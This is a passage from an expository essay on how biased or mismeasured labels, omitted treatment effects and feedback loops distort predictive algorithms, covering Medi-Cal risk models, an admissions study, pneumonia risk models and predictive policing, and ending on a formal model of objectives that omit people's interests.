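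Nobody seems to have published a count of the organisations that still choose patients by predicted cost. Coots and colleagues call it "a common strategy", but they cite only the 2019 study for this. More recent evidence comes from the California Department of Health Care Services (DHCS), which runs Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance for people on low incomes. DHCS wrote in its *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2025) that most traditional risk models often focus on past cost and use of services, and that the companies running Medi-Cal plans have used a variety of tools, many of them commercial. DHCS had a reason to stress the faults of existing tools because it was introducing its own alternative, but it also knows the plans well. Cost-based selection was probably still widespread in 2025.

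Risk scores are also used to set payments. A practice note from the American Academy of Actuaries (2026) covers tools that adjust how much states pay the companies that manage care under Medicaid, the national programme that includes Medi-Cal. Expected cost is a much more sensible target here, because the state needs to know what a plan's members are likely to cost. The same score can therefore suit a payment formula but be a poor way to choose patients. Even in a payment formula, figures based on past spending could underfund care for groups that have received too little of it.

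Some newer tools predict health outcomes instead of costs. The Hilltop Institute's *Hilltop Prediction Models Specifications and Codebook* (2026) describes models that Maryland's primary care programme uses. One of them predicts hospital admissions that count as avoidable under federal definitions. This outcome resembles the avoidable-cost label in the 2019 study, but it does not include costs.

The American Heart Association has also broadened what its risk calculator predicts. Coots and colleagues explain that an early and influential score, the Framingham Risk Score, predicted only coronary heart disease, so it missed heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. The association's newer equations, PREVENT, also cover heart failure. They leave out race but include a measure of deprivation in the patient's postal area.

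California's Department of Health Care Services built ten models, five for adults and five for children, to sort Medi-Cal members into low, medium and high risk. None of the models predicts cost. For example, the model of adults' physical health predicts whether, in the next year, a person will die, develop a serious new illness, have an unplanned hospital admission or go to an emergency department at least three times. The groups the department modelled had about 13 million members in January 2023.

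Four of the ten models are designed to identify people likely to go without care they need, such as adults who have been in hospital but do not see a primary care doctor afterwards. Using cost as a label makes people who cannot get treatment look healthy, and these models are a direct response to that problem. DHCS found that such underuse was one of the main reasons its models rated adults as high-risk.

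These labels also have problems. One identifies adults who have had no medical or pharmacy claims for two years and will probably have none in the next. Some of these people face serious barriers to care, but others are healthy and have no reason to see a doctor. Hospital admissions and emergency visits also depend partly on whether people can get to a hospital. The models use only insurance claims and enrolment records, so DHCS could not check them against laboratory results the way Obermeyer and colleagues did.

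DHCS tested the models for bias by comparing recall, the proportion of people with a bad outcome whom the models had rated as high-risk, across groups defined by characteristics such as race, language and sex. It wanted each group's recall to be within 20 per cent of the statewide average, and the version it chose met this standard for all but one group of adults and one group of children. However, a test like this relies on the labels being correct. The 2019 algorithm also looked fair when the researchers compared its scores with the label it was trained to predict, and the bias appeared only when they used a different measure of health.

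California's models also use race as an input, unlike the 2019 algorithm. This does not necessarily make them less fair, because their effects depend more on what they predict and how the plans use the results.

It is too early to know how well the new system works. Health plans must start using it on 1 January 2027 to decide whom to contact first and what help to offer, according to DHCS's *About RSST*. In July 2026, DHCS's *Submission Instructions for PHM Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering (RSST) Implementation Plans* (2026) explained how health plans should submit their implementation plans. DHCS designed the system to support the health plans' existing tools, not replace them, so cost-based scores may continue to influence who gets extra help.

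## How errors in labels become biased predictions

Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who both worked on the health-cost study, had warned about the general problem before that study was published. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), they pointed out that medical records measure both patients' characteristics and their outcomes imperfectly, and argued that an algorithm trained on such records can reproduce and even magnify errors in human judgment. They made a similar argument about race in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), adding that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds. Fairly simple algebra shows how errors in the labels get into the predictions, and how much of the error carries over.

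### From a biased label to a biased score

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied label bias using 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy. Each application included a résumé, transcripts, essays and three letters of recommendation, and admissions officers had scored it from 4 to 20. To know how much label bias there was, the researchers treated the officers' scores as the truth and added their own errors. They drew a random number with an average of b for each applicant, then added it to the score for men and subtracted it for women. The researchers therefore introduced the male advantage described below, and it is not evidence that the programme favoured men.

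Let T be the true outcome (here, the officers' original score) and B the error, so that the label is Y = T + B. A model that minimises squared error gives each applicant the average label among applicants with the same inputs, X. That average has two parts:

E(Y | X) = E(T | X) + E(B | X)

The first part is what the model would predict if the labels were correct, and the second is the error it picks up from them. Suppose the error averages m for men and f for women and, within each gender, is unrelated to what the application contains. Gender is not one of the inputs, but the inputs may give it away. If p(X) is the probability that an applicant with inputs X is a man, then:

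E(B | X) = m × p(X) + f × (1 − p(X)) = f + (m − f) × p(X)

If m is larger than f, applicants get a higher score the more their applications resemble those of men.

To measure the effect, Isley and colleagues borrowed a method from social science called an audit study. Mullainathan had run one of the first of these with the economist Marianne Bertrand. They sent employers job applications that were identical except for the name, and names like Lakisha and Jamal got fewer callbacks than names like Emily and Greg. Isley and colleagues used language models to write a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles and details such as membership of a sorority. The "audit bias" of a scoring model is the average score of the male versions minus the average score of the female versions. The lone f in the formula above appears in both averages and cancels out, which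 leaves:

audit bias = baseline + (m − f) × Δp

The baseline is the audit bias the model would have with correct labels. Δp is the average difference in p(X) between the male and female versions, so it measures how strongly the inputs reveal gender.

The researchers turned the documents into about 1,000 numbers per applicant, mostly text embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text). They left out gender, but Δp was still 0.91. With b = 1, the errors average +1 for men and −1 for women, so m − f is 2 and label bias adds 2 × 0.91 = 1.82 points. The baseline was −0.64, so the total is 1.18 points in favour of men, a large gap when most applicants score between 10 and 17. As the researchers increased b, the audit bias measured in the fitted models broadly followed the formula. When b reached 2.5, a policy of admitting the top 20 per cent admitted almost no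 women, and the average original score of those admitted had also fallen.

The baseline is negative (−0.64 ± 0.56), so a model trained on the unaltered scores slightly favoured women, though the size of this bias is uncertain. The bias does not seem to come from the officers, because Isley and colleagues found no significant gender difference in the original scores after adjusting for what officers look for. They suggest that the embeddings missed something relevant to admission on which the women happened to do better, such as details of past academic performance, and that the model used signs of gender as a stand-in. In a linear model, an input contributes to audit bias if it changes with the gender cues and has a nonzero weight in the prediction.

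The same thing may have happened with Amazon's résumé tool, which penalised mentions of women's activities. The usual explanation is that past hiring was biased, but Isley and colleagues point out that a model could have learned the same penalty from fair hiring decisions if its inputs left out relevant qualifications that differed between men and women. Better labels would not help if the problem is a missing input.

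The formula supports the claim that algorithms reproduce label bias, but not quite the claim that they magnify it. Δp cannot be larger than 1, so the model's scores reproduce at most the average gap in the labels. However, the model makes the error more consistent. With b = 1, the random errors raised about one woman in six above her original score. A model averages over many applicants, which smooths out these random errors, so it applies something close to the full penalty to every application that looks female. An organisation can also apply one model to far more people than any single biased officer could assess, which is probably the more important way algorithms scale up bias.

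### How much the inputs reveal about group membership

If the formula is right, the same label bias should do more harm where the inputs reveal group membership more clearly. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven well-known datasets in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. In the training data, they changed some of a disadvantaged group's favourable labels, such as "repaid the loan", to unfavourable ones, and they left the test data unchanged. They then measured the "equal opportunity" gap. Among people whose real label is favourable, this is the difference between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups in the share for whom the model correctly predicts that label.

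The researchers also trained a separate model to guess each person's group from the other inputs. The table gives its AU-ROC, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Data and groups compared | AU-ROC for guessing group | Gap with no labels changed | Gap with 20% changed | Gap with all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
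| Income, married and unmarried people | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Violent crime rates, by ethnicity | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Income, men and women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin conditions, light and dark skin | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
| Credit risk, older and younger people | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data), by race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, by ethnicity | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

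The gap grew most in the four comparisons where the inputs revealed people's group most clearly, and hardly changed in the last two. But there were only eight comparisons, and the datasets also differed in other ways. A second experiment provides better evidence. Ceccon and colleagues removed inputs from the same dataset one at a time, starting with the one most closely correlated with group membership. As the inputs revealed less about the group, the same number of changed labels produced a smaller gap.

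The error can remain even when the gap between groups is smaller. When a model cannot tell the groups apart, p(X) is about the same for everyone and the error is spread across the groups. This happened in the employment data, where the model also became worse at recognising favourable outcomes in the advantaged group, whose labels had not been altered. Looking only at the gap would therefore understate the harm done by the bad labels.

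Ceccon and colleagues also found that removing the disadvantaged group from the training data usually made little difference to the gap. When they changed 20 per cent of the group's favourable labels, the gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight comparisons. They conclude that including a group with biased labels can be worse than leaving it out. The result is suggestive, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

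Training on biased labels may lead a model to distinguish between groups. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, studied models that outline objects in images, such as skin lesions. When they distorted the outlines for one group in the training data, the model's learned features separated the groups more clearly. This makes sense, because information about the group helps a model predict labels that depend on it.

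### When an extra input makes predictions worse

Removing inputs can discard useful information, so engineers usually give a model all the data they have and expect it to learn to ignore whatever doesn't improve its predictions. However, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that extra inputs can make predictions worse when the label is a proxy. They had in mind the risk scores that American judges use when deciding whether to detain someone after an arrest. The judge wants to know whether the person will commit a crime, but the label records whether the police arrest them again.

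Their theorem compares two models that predict the same label. One uses a set of inputs X, and the other uses X and an extra input Z. For each model, take the average squared difference between its predictions and the true outcome T. The theorem says:

error with Z − error without Z = G − 2C

G is how much adding Z to the original inputs, X, reduces the squared error in predicting the label. It is never negative, because with enough training data, extra information can't make a model worse at predicting the label it was trained on. C is the average covariance between the fuller model's predictions and the true outcome among people with the same X, so it is positive when those with higher predictions tend to have higher outcomes.

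So Z improves predictions of the truth only if C is more than half of G. If C is zero or negative, adding Z makes the predictions worse, unless it leaves them unchanged. For models that are linear in Z, the paper's simpler rule is to leave Z out if, among people with the same X, Z is uncorrelated with the true outcome, or its correlations with the label and the true outcome have opposite signs.

The paper's arrest example suggests that the rule applies more often than one might expect. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If police are more likely to catch people there, that person has probably committed fewer offences than the other. Assuming that the neighbourhood itself has no effect on behaviour, they are also less likely to offend in future. They are still more likely to be arrested again, because more police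 are watching. A model that includes the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for this person, and a judge who reads the score as a risk of crime will wrongly conclude that they are more likely to offend.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also describe this situation with a set of equations in which every variable has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Three links matter here: the effect of policing on arrests, the effect of offending on arrests, and the correlation between past and future offending. If all three are 0.4 and neighbourhood has no effect on offending, the equations give the following average squared errors:

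| Inputs | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting offending |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 1. Adding the neighbourhood therefore improves predictions of arrest but makes predictions of offending worse than simply using the average. G is about 0.115 and C about −0.024, so G − 2C is 0.16, the difference between the two figures in the last column.

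Extra inputs can do harm only if the label errors are related to the inputs. The paper proves that if the errors are unrelated to neighbourhood or any other input, as when a clerk loses arrest records at random, extra inputs can only help, as the conventional view holds.

The case for leaving neighbourhood out also depends on neighbourhood having little effect on crime, which many people would dispute, since police departments often send more officers to places with more crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested how much this matters using data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. They knew who was arrested again but not who offended again, so they simulated offending under a range of assumptions. They compared people of the same age with the same number of past arrests. The model without neighbourhood did better if those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely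 to offend, while the model with neighbourhood did better if they were sufficiently more likely to. We cannot tell from arrest records alone which is true, so anyone who decides to include neighbourhood has to justify an assumption about crime and policing.

### Technical remedies for label bias

The best remedy is usually a better label, as in the health-cost case, but there may not be one. Label error enters the formula for audit bias as the product (m − f) × Δp, so a team without a better label can try to reduce either factor, by correcting the error or by stopping the inputs from revealing the group.

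**Reweighting** corrects the error by changing how much each record counts in training. Suppose 50 of 100 women applying for a job are well qualified, but past managers wrongly rejected a fifth of those 50. The records will show 40 suitable women and 60 unsuitable ones. Giving each "suitable" record a weight of 1.25 and each "unsuitable" one a weight of 0.83 restores the balance to 50–50. Related methods instead adjust the loss function to allow for error rates that differ between groups.

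Reweighting requires knowing the error rate, which is difficult. If the managers had made no mistakes, the same weights would overstate the women's qualifications. Isley and colleagues did not test reweighting, but they object that it relies on strong assumptions about how bias enters the labels. Parikh and colleagues likewise say that existing tools need either true labels or a known bias, but that label bias is mostly a problem where true labels are impossible or expensive to get.

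Their own method for images needs less information, but someone still has to know which group has the cleaner labels. The method treats that group's outlines as the reference, ignores the edges of the other group's outlines during training, and then draws every outline in the reference group's style. The researchers propose choosing the reference group automatically by picking the one whose labels the model fits more easily early in training, but they acknowledge that those images may simply be easier to outline.

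**Removing group cues**, or redaction, changes the inputs. Isley and colleagues replaced names with placeholders and "he" or "she" with "they" before creating the embeddings. This guarantees an audit bias of zero, because the male and female versions of an application become identical. But redaction removes all information about gender only if someone can find every cue. After redaction, a model could still identify applicants' gender with an AU-ROC of 0.81, down from 0.996, presumably from subtle patterns in what applicants had done and how they and their referees wrote. Label bias can enter the scores through those patterns, and an audit that changes only names and pronouns will not detect it.

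**Orthogonalisation** deals with subtle patterns by adjusting the embeddings until they no longer carry information about gender. If it works completely, the scores are also independent of gender, and women's share of those admitted will on average equal their share of applicants. Equal shares are appropriate only if the men and women who apply are equally well qualified. If women make up half of the applicants but 60 per cent of the strongest ones, orthogonalisation will turn away some of these strong women in favour of weaker men. In the admissions data, it removed only part of the audit bias and admitted students with lower original scores than the best method did. Isley and colleagues add that American courts might regard it as illegal gender balancing.

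**Marginalisation** keeps all the information but scores each application twice, once as male and once as female, and takes a weighted average of the two scores. This also guarantees zero audit bias. It assumes that any difference between the two scores is unfair, which the negative baseline shows can be wrong. With unaltered labels, the female version scored 0.64 points higher on average, because gender was a proxy for qualifications that the embeddings had not captured. Averaging with equal weights would lower a typical woman's score by about 0.32 points and raise a typical man's by the same amount, even though the officers had not been unfair to men. Marginalisation generally did better than orthogonalisation and redaction, but it admitted weaker students and substantially fewer women than the method Isley and colleagues prefer.

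That method, **rubric embeddings**, builds the scoring model's inputs from scratch, using only what experts consider relevant. The researchers worked with the programme's admissions staff to draw up 396 measures, such as grades in calculus, years of work in each sector and the strength of a referee's endorsement. A language model then extracted these from each application, and the scoring model used them in place of the text embeddings. The approach assumes that experts can list nearly everything that should count, and that the language model extracts the measures accurately and without gender bias.

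The rubric models' audit bias stayed close to zero however large an advantage the researchers gave men. These models also admitted the most women and the students with the highest original scores. Another model could still predict gender from the rubric, with an AU-ROC of 0.62, but the signal was much weaker than in the text embeddings. Combining the rubric with the text embeddings brought the label bias back. The combined model was better at predicting the altered scores and worse at predicting the original ones, which is consistent with the theorem on extra inputs.

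The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, however, because the researchers based it on the guide that officers use to score applicants, so one would expect it to recover those officers' scores well. Isley and colleagues partly addressed this by using a different outcome, first-year grades in quantitative courses among students who enrolled in 2024. When they inflated men's grades and lowered women's, rubric models again selected stronger students than text embeddings did. But this test included only admitted applicants, and their applications did not have male and female versions with which to measure audit bias.

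Rubrics also fail when the bias in the labels is tied to something that belongs in the rubric. In another test, the researchers raised the scores of applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's. The rubric included an applicant's subject because it is a legitimate consideration, and the model learned to give it too much weight. Audit bias was still almost zero, because the audit changed applicants' names but left their degrees the same. As the advantage grew, the rubric models chose students with lower and lower original scores, and eventually did worse than text embeddings. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by exempting those three subjects from the usual penalty that keeps weights small. Even so, real prejudice may often take this form, with an employer undervaluing the kinds of experience that women tend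 to have, and a rubric offers little protection against it.

A rubric also takes a lot of work to build and leaves out group membership even where it might be relevant, as in some medical predictions. The admissions study covers a single programme, and the researchers did not repeat the extraction with a language model from another company. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a different setting, the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. When people's preferences between answers were biased by gender, ordinary reward models largely copied the bias, while rubric-based ones passed on much less of it. Three researchers worked on both papers, so other teams still need to test the idea.

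All these methods leave a team unsure whether its predictions of the true outcome have improved, because it can test them only against the biased label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample of people, even one too small to train a model. For instance, an employer could ask several experienced managers to assess 200 past applicants independently and in depth, then check which version of its model agrees with them best.

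## When the data record a different situation from the one that matters

A team cannot check its model against a small sample of true outcomes if the outcome it cares about never happened. Even if a hospital records whether a patient survived in intensive care, nobody can observe whether the same patient would have survived at home.

In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) argues that medical data usually record a different situation from the one doctors need to know about. When doctors decide whom to treat, they want to know how different patients would do under the same treatment. When they decide whom to test, they want to know what each patient's diagnosis would be if everyone had an equally prompt and accurate test. Hospital records instead show what happened to people whom doctors had already treated and tested differently.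 Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias, and it remains even if every record is correct. A better label reduced the bias in the health-cost case, but it would not fully solve this problem, because even a count of illnesses, which is closer to need than cost is, records how ill people became with the care they happened to get.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. On one dataset the best model, a neural network, had an AU-ROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler standard method. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the team still decided not to use the neural network on patients.

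The warning came from a different model, which was less accurate but expressed what it had learned as readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The rule was true of the data, even though doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. The doctors inferred that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they said most such patients had "probably" been admitted at once. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

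Some invented figures show how an accurate model can mislead. Suppose pneumonia kills 25 per cent of patients with asthma who stay at home and 5 per cent of those in intensive care. If 90 out of 100 patients with asthma go to intensive care, on average 4.5 die there and 2.5 die at home, a death rate of 7 per cent. If 11 per cent of other patients die, the model will correctly predict that patients with asthma are less likely to die. In the notation used earlier, E(Y | X) is 0.07 for patients with asthma, while E(Y(0) | X), their risk without admission, is 0.25. A hospital that relied on the first number and sent them all home would raise their death rate from 7 to 25 per cent.

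Nobody could read the neural network to confirm that it had learned the same rule, but the team assumed that it had. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns they did not know about. For instance, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, because pregnant women also get aggressive treatment. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma rule too, but they could correct it by changing one weight. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 patients from the project, they found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and they suspect the same cause.

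Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. It becomes dangerous only when someone uses it to decide who gets that care.

Tal defines the right target here as the risk of death if all patients received the same quality of care, but this leaves open which care they would receive. If everyone went to intensive care, asthma might make little difference to the risk. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know the risk at home and how far admission would reduce it. Tal acknowledges that doctors may want predictions under several different treatments. The team therefore has to specify which treatments to consider, based on the decision the prediction will inform.

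### Skin cancers that doctors find late

Tal's other main example is unequal diagnosis. Screening tools for skin cancer learn from lesions that pathologists have examined by biopsy. Even if every biopsy result is correct, early cancers in Black patients may be underrepresented in the data, because Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage. A model could then learn to recognise cancers as they look when doctors usually find them, and miss the early ones it was meant to catch. Doctors want to predict the diagnosis each patient would have received if diagnosis were equally reliable for Black and white patients.

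This example is less convincing than the pneumonia one. Tal does not test a model, and for the late diagnoses he cites a study of one rare cancer, mycosis fungoides. The example is also hard to separate from the problem of unrepresentative samples, which Tal's broad definition of label bias includes. If clinics examined more Black patients early and added those cases to the data, the tool would probably improve. But more records from the same hospitals would still not show how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma, because doctors there would keep treating them first.

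### A remedy from the science of measurement

Physicists who measure time have a similar problem, and Tal thinks medicine can learn from how they handle it. The second is defined as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a caesium atom undisturbed by anything, including gravity, heat and other atoms. No laboratory can produce such an atom, so laboratories build clocks that come close and estimate how far each one departs from the ideal. For example, they vary the density of the atoms in the clock and work out what its frequency would have been at zero density. They include the uncertainty of that estimate in the clock's stated accuracy.

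Tal wants the makers of medical tools to work the same way. They and the tool's future users would state which conditions must be equal in the imagined situation. The makers would then form and test hypotheses about how that situation differs from the real one, using clinical knowledge, readable models and statistical methods for separating cause from correlation. Finally, they would report how accurately the tool predicts the outcome that matters, with a margin of uncertainty, instead of how often it matches the labels. By this standard, correcting the asthma rule makes the model fairer and more accurate, even though it fits the records less well.

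Any team could take the first step now, and it would have been enough to flag the problem with asthma. Estimating the margin of uncertainty is much harder, because a hospital cannot send patients with asthma home at random to see how many die, whereas physicists can change the density of atoms at will. Physicists also have an excellent theory of caesium and more than a dozen top-grade clocks to compare. Tal concedes that methods for reporting this kind of information are at a very early stage in machine learning, and he does not work out a margin for the pneumonia model. A credible margin is most likely where something unrelated to people's health, such as a lottery, has decided who got treatment.

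### Correcting for treatment and faulty labels together

Many datasets have both faulty labels and unequal treatment. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, found both when they reanalysed the health-cost data. As a sign of medical need, cost had a false positive rate of 37 per cent in the whole population and 64 per cent among patients enrolled in the care programme. Its false negative rate was 38 per cent overall and 13 per cent among those enrolled. This is probably because enrolled patients were supervised more closely and so had higher bills for the same level of need.

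Their method estimates risk separately for each possible decision. Let t be the decision, with 1 for treatment and 0 for none. For people with characteristics x, let η*ₜ(x) be the true probability of a bad outcome under that decision, and ηₜ(x) the probability that the label records one. If the label invents a bad outcome at rate αₜ and misses a real one at rate βₜ, then:

ηₜ(x) = (1 − βₜ) × η*ₜ(x) + αₜ × (1 − η*ₜ(x))

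Solving for the true risk gives:

η*ₜ(x) = (ηₜ(x) − αₜ) / (1 − αₜ − βₜ)

Suppose records show heart attacks in 20 per cent of a group of untreated patients, with a false positive rate of 5 per cent and a miss rate of 35 per cent. The true risk is then (0.20 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.35), or 25 per cent. The method builds this correction into the loss function. It also gives extra weight to people who received an unusual decision for someone like them. If nine in ten similar patients received treatment, the untreated patient counts as ten when the model learns to predict risk without treatment.

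This method works only under strong assumptions. Every kind of person must have had some chance of each decision. If every patient with asthma had gone to intensive care, reweighting could not show how they would have done at home. The data must also include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, so the method fails if doctors admitted patients who looked frail and nobody recorded that. Guerdan and colleagues think this is probably the most demanding assumption. The method also assumes that the label's error rates depend only on the true outcome and the decision. This excludes errors that vary by group, although they say their method can be combined with others designed to handle such errors.

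The team also needs to know the error rates or be able to infer them from other facts. For example, if doctors are certain that some untreated patients are at no risk, any bad outcomes in those patients' records must be false positives.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true outcomes. The table shows how accurately models trained on 60,000 simulated cases predicted what would happen without treatment, in three of the researchers' five settings. The "labels only" model had perfect labels but ignored treatment.

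| What the model corrects | 40% of bad outcomes missed, no false positives | 20% missed, 20% false positives | None missed, 40% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 54% | 55% | 47% |
| Labels only | 62% | 60% | 61% |
| Treatment only | 51% | 75% | 62% |
| Both, with known error rates | 74% | 73% | 75% |
| Both, with estimated error rates | 69% | 67% | 65% |

Without a correction for treatment, even perfect labels never raised accuracy much above 60 per cent. Correcting only for treatment worked very well when the two kinds of label error were equally common, because balanced errors do not change which outcome looks more likely. When the labels missed many bad outcomes but included no false ones, the same correction did slightly worse than no correction. The joint method was reliable when the error rates were known. When they had to be estimated, the treatment-only model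 did better in two of the five settings.

Tests on data from two real trials, a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon and a job-training programme, had a similar result. In both tests, the researchers deliberately altered some labels. When the error rates were known, the joint method estimated the effect of treatment about as well as a model trained on the true labels. It did poorly when it relied on the assumption that some people were certain to have the bad outcome, because the highest risk in the Oregon data was only about 85 per cent. A team without true outcomes could not have discovered that mistake from its data, so the method mainly suits organisations with a trustworthy outside estimate of how often their labels are wrong.

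### Predictions that change the next records

In these examples, people made the decisions before the model existed. Once an organisation acts on a model's predictions, those predictions affect the data the model is trained on next. Predictive policing is the best-known case. Software such as PredPol ranks small areas by expected crime, police patrol the highest-ranked areas, and the crimes they discover are added to the data. Arrest records partly measure police activity, as in the earlier example of a heavily policed neighbourhood, so the totals can mislead even when every record is correct.

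*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the process as an urn of red and black balls. Each red ball is a recorded crime in neighbourhood A, and each black ball is a recorded crime in neighbourhood B. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

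Suppose that a patrol discovers a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B, so that B has 52.4 per cent of the crime. To simplify the urn, suppose also that the police make 1,000 patrols a month and divide them in proportion to the previous month's discoveries, starting with an even split. On average, this happens:

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes discovered in A | Crimes discovered in B |
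|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |
| 21 | 129 | 871 | 13 | 96 |
| 51 | 8 | 992 | 1 | 109 |

The split in the second month is exactly right. But the police then read the new totals as if they had patrolled both places equally, so they count B's slightly higher crime rate again every month. After about four years they have almost stopped visiting A, which has nearly half the crime.

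Ensign and colleagues prove that, in the full urn model, the police will eventually send every patrol to B. If the two crime rates are equal, the split can settle almost anywhere, depending on the starting records and early luck, and the police never learn that the rates are the same. However, the shift to B can be very slow, because the basic urn never discards a ball and so each new discovery matters less than the one before. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, B's share takes roughly 1.4 million daily patrols to reach two thirds. The loop is a practical danger mainly when a system relies on recent data, as PredPol does, or when crime rates differ more.

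The paper also simulates patrols in Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use from public health data as a proxy for true crime. Of the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the first should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols. When the model learned only from crimes that police discovered and gradually discounted old records, it eventually sent every patrol there. Giving equal weight to crimes reported by residents made the error much smaller, and the paper's formula implies a share of about 60 per cent. This result assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. The model also leaves out deterrence, which could slow the feedback loop by reducing crime where police patrol.

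As a simple correction, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the crimes discovered in places that police visit more. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the police discard 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. In simulations this brought PredPol's predictions back to around the true split, though they remained noisy. The correction might not work if officers are more likely to discover an offence in some places than in others.

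### Evidence from police departments

The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol, without knowing whether an algorithm or a human analyst had chosen them. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found that each ethnic group's share of arrests did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. Arrests inside the marked areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had more crime, and total arrests in the divisions did not rise.

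This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did. It is little help in judging feedback, because the algorithm learned from reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, not from arrests, and the trial lasted less than eight months in each division. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, several of the researchers who wrote a 2015 study of the trial had a financial stake in PredPol. Brantingham and Mohler co-wrote that study. A randomised trial of another predictive model, in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to the same review.

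Using reported crimes weakens the feedback loop but creates a different gap, because some communities report crime less often. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe a simulation of Bogotá in which models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts with low reporting, which would leave people there with too little protection.

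*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation by the news outlet The Markup, which found that predictions from systems in use in American cities were often orders of magnitude higher in neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. The difference could be due to feedback, more reported crime or both.

Researchers still rely heavily on simulation to study effects over time. Semsar and colleagues used Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols under PredPol and under hot spot policing, the older practice of patrolling wherever recorded crime clusters. Both methods concentrated patrols as time went on. PredPol had the smallest average gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in their share of police in five of eight scenarios, but the researchers warn that it amplified bias faster and might do worse over a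 longer period. In some scenarios patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias can vary from city to city. Because the researchers treated recorded crimes as the true total, they could not detect bias already in the records.

To find out whether its system has such a loop, a city needs a measure of crime that does not depend on where police patrol, such as a survey of victims. Residents could also point out what is missing from the records, but LaCroix observes that the communities most affected by these systems have the least opportunity to correct them.

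## Objectives that leave out the interests of affected people

Some systems accurately measure and achieve their operators' objective but leave some people worse off because the objective never included those people's interests. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, these systems are directly aligned but not socially aligned. Their operators already have what they want, unlike a city that wants to police fairly and so has a reason to look for better records.

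### What happens to the things an objective ignores

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a system whose objective covers only part of what a person wants. The person cares about L attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The objective includes only J of these attributes (J < L), and the system keeps raising its score for as long as it can.

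The first theorem is that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, and score higher, so it would not have finished optimising.

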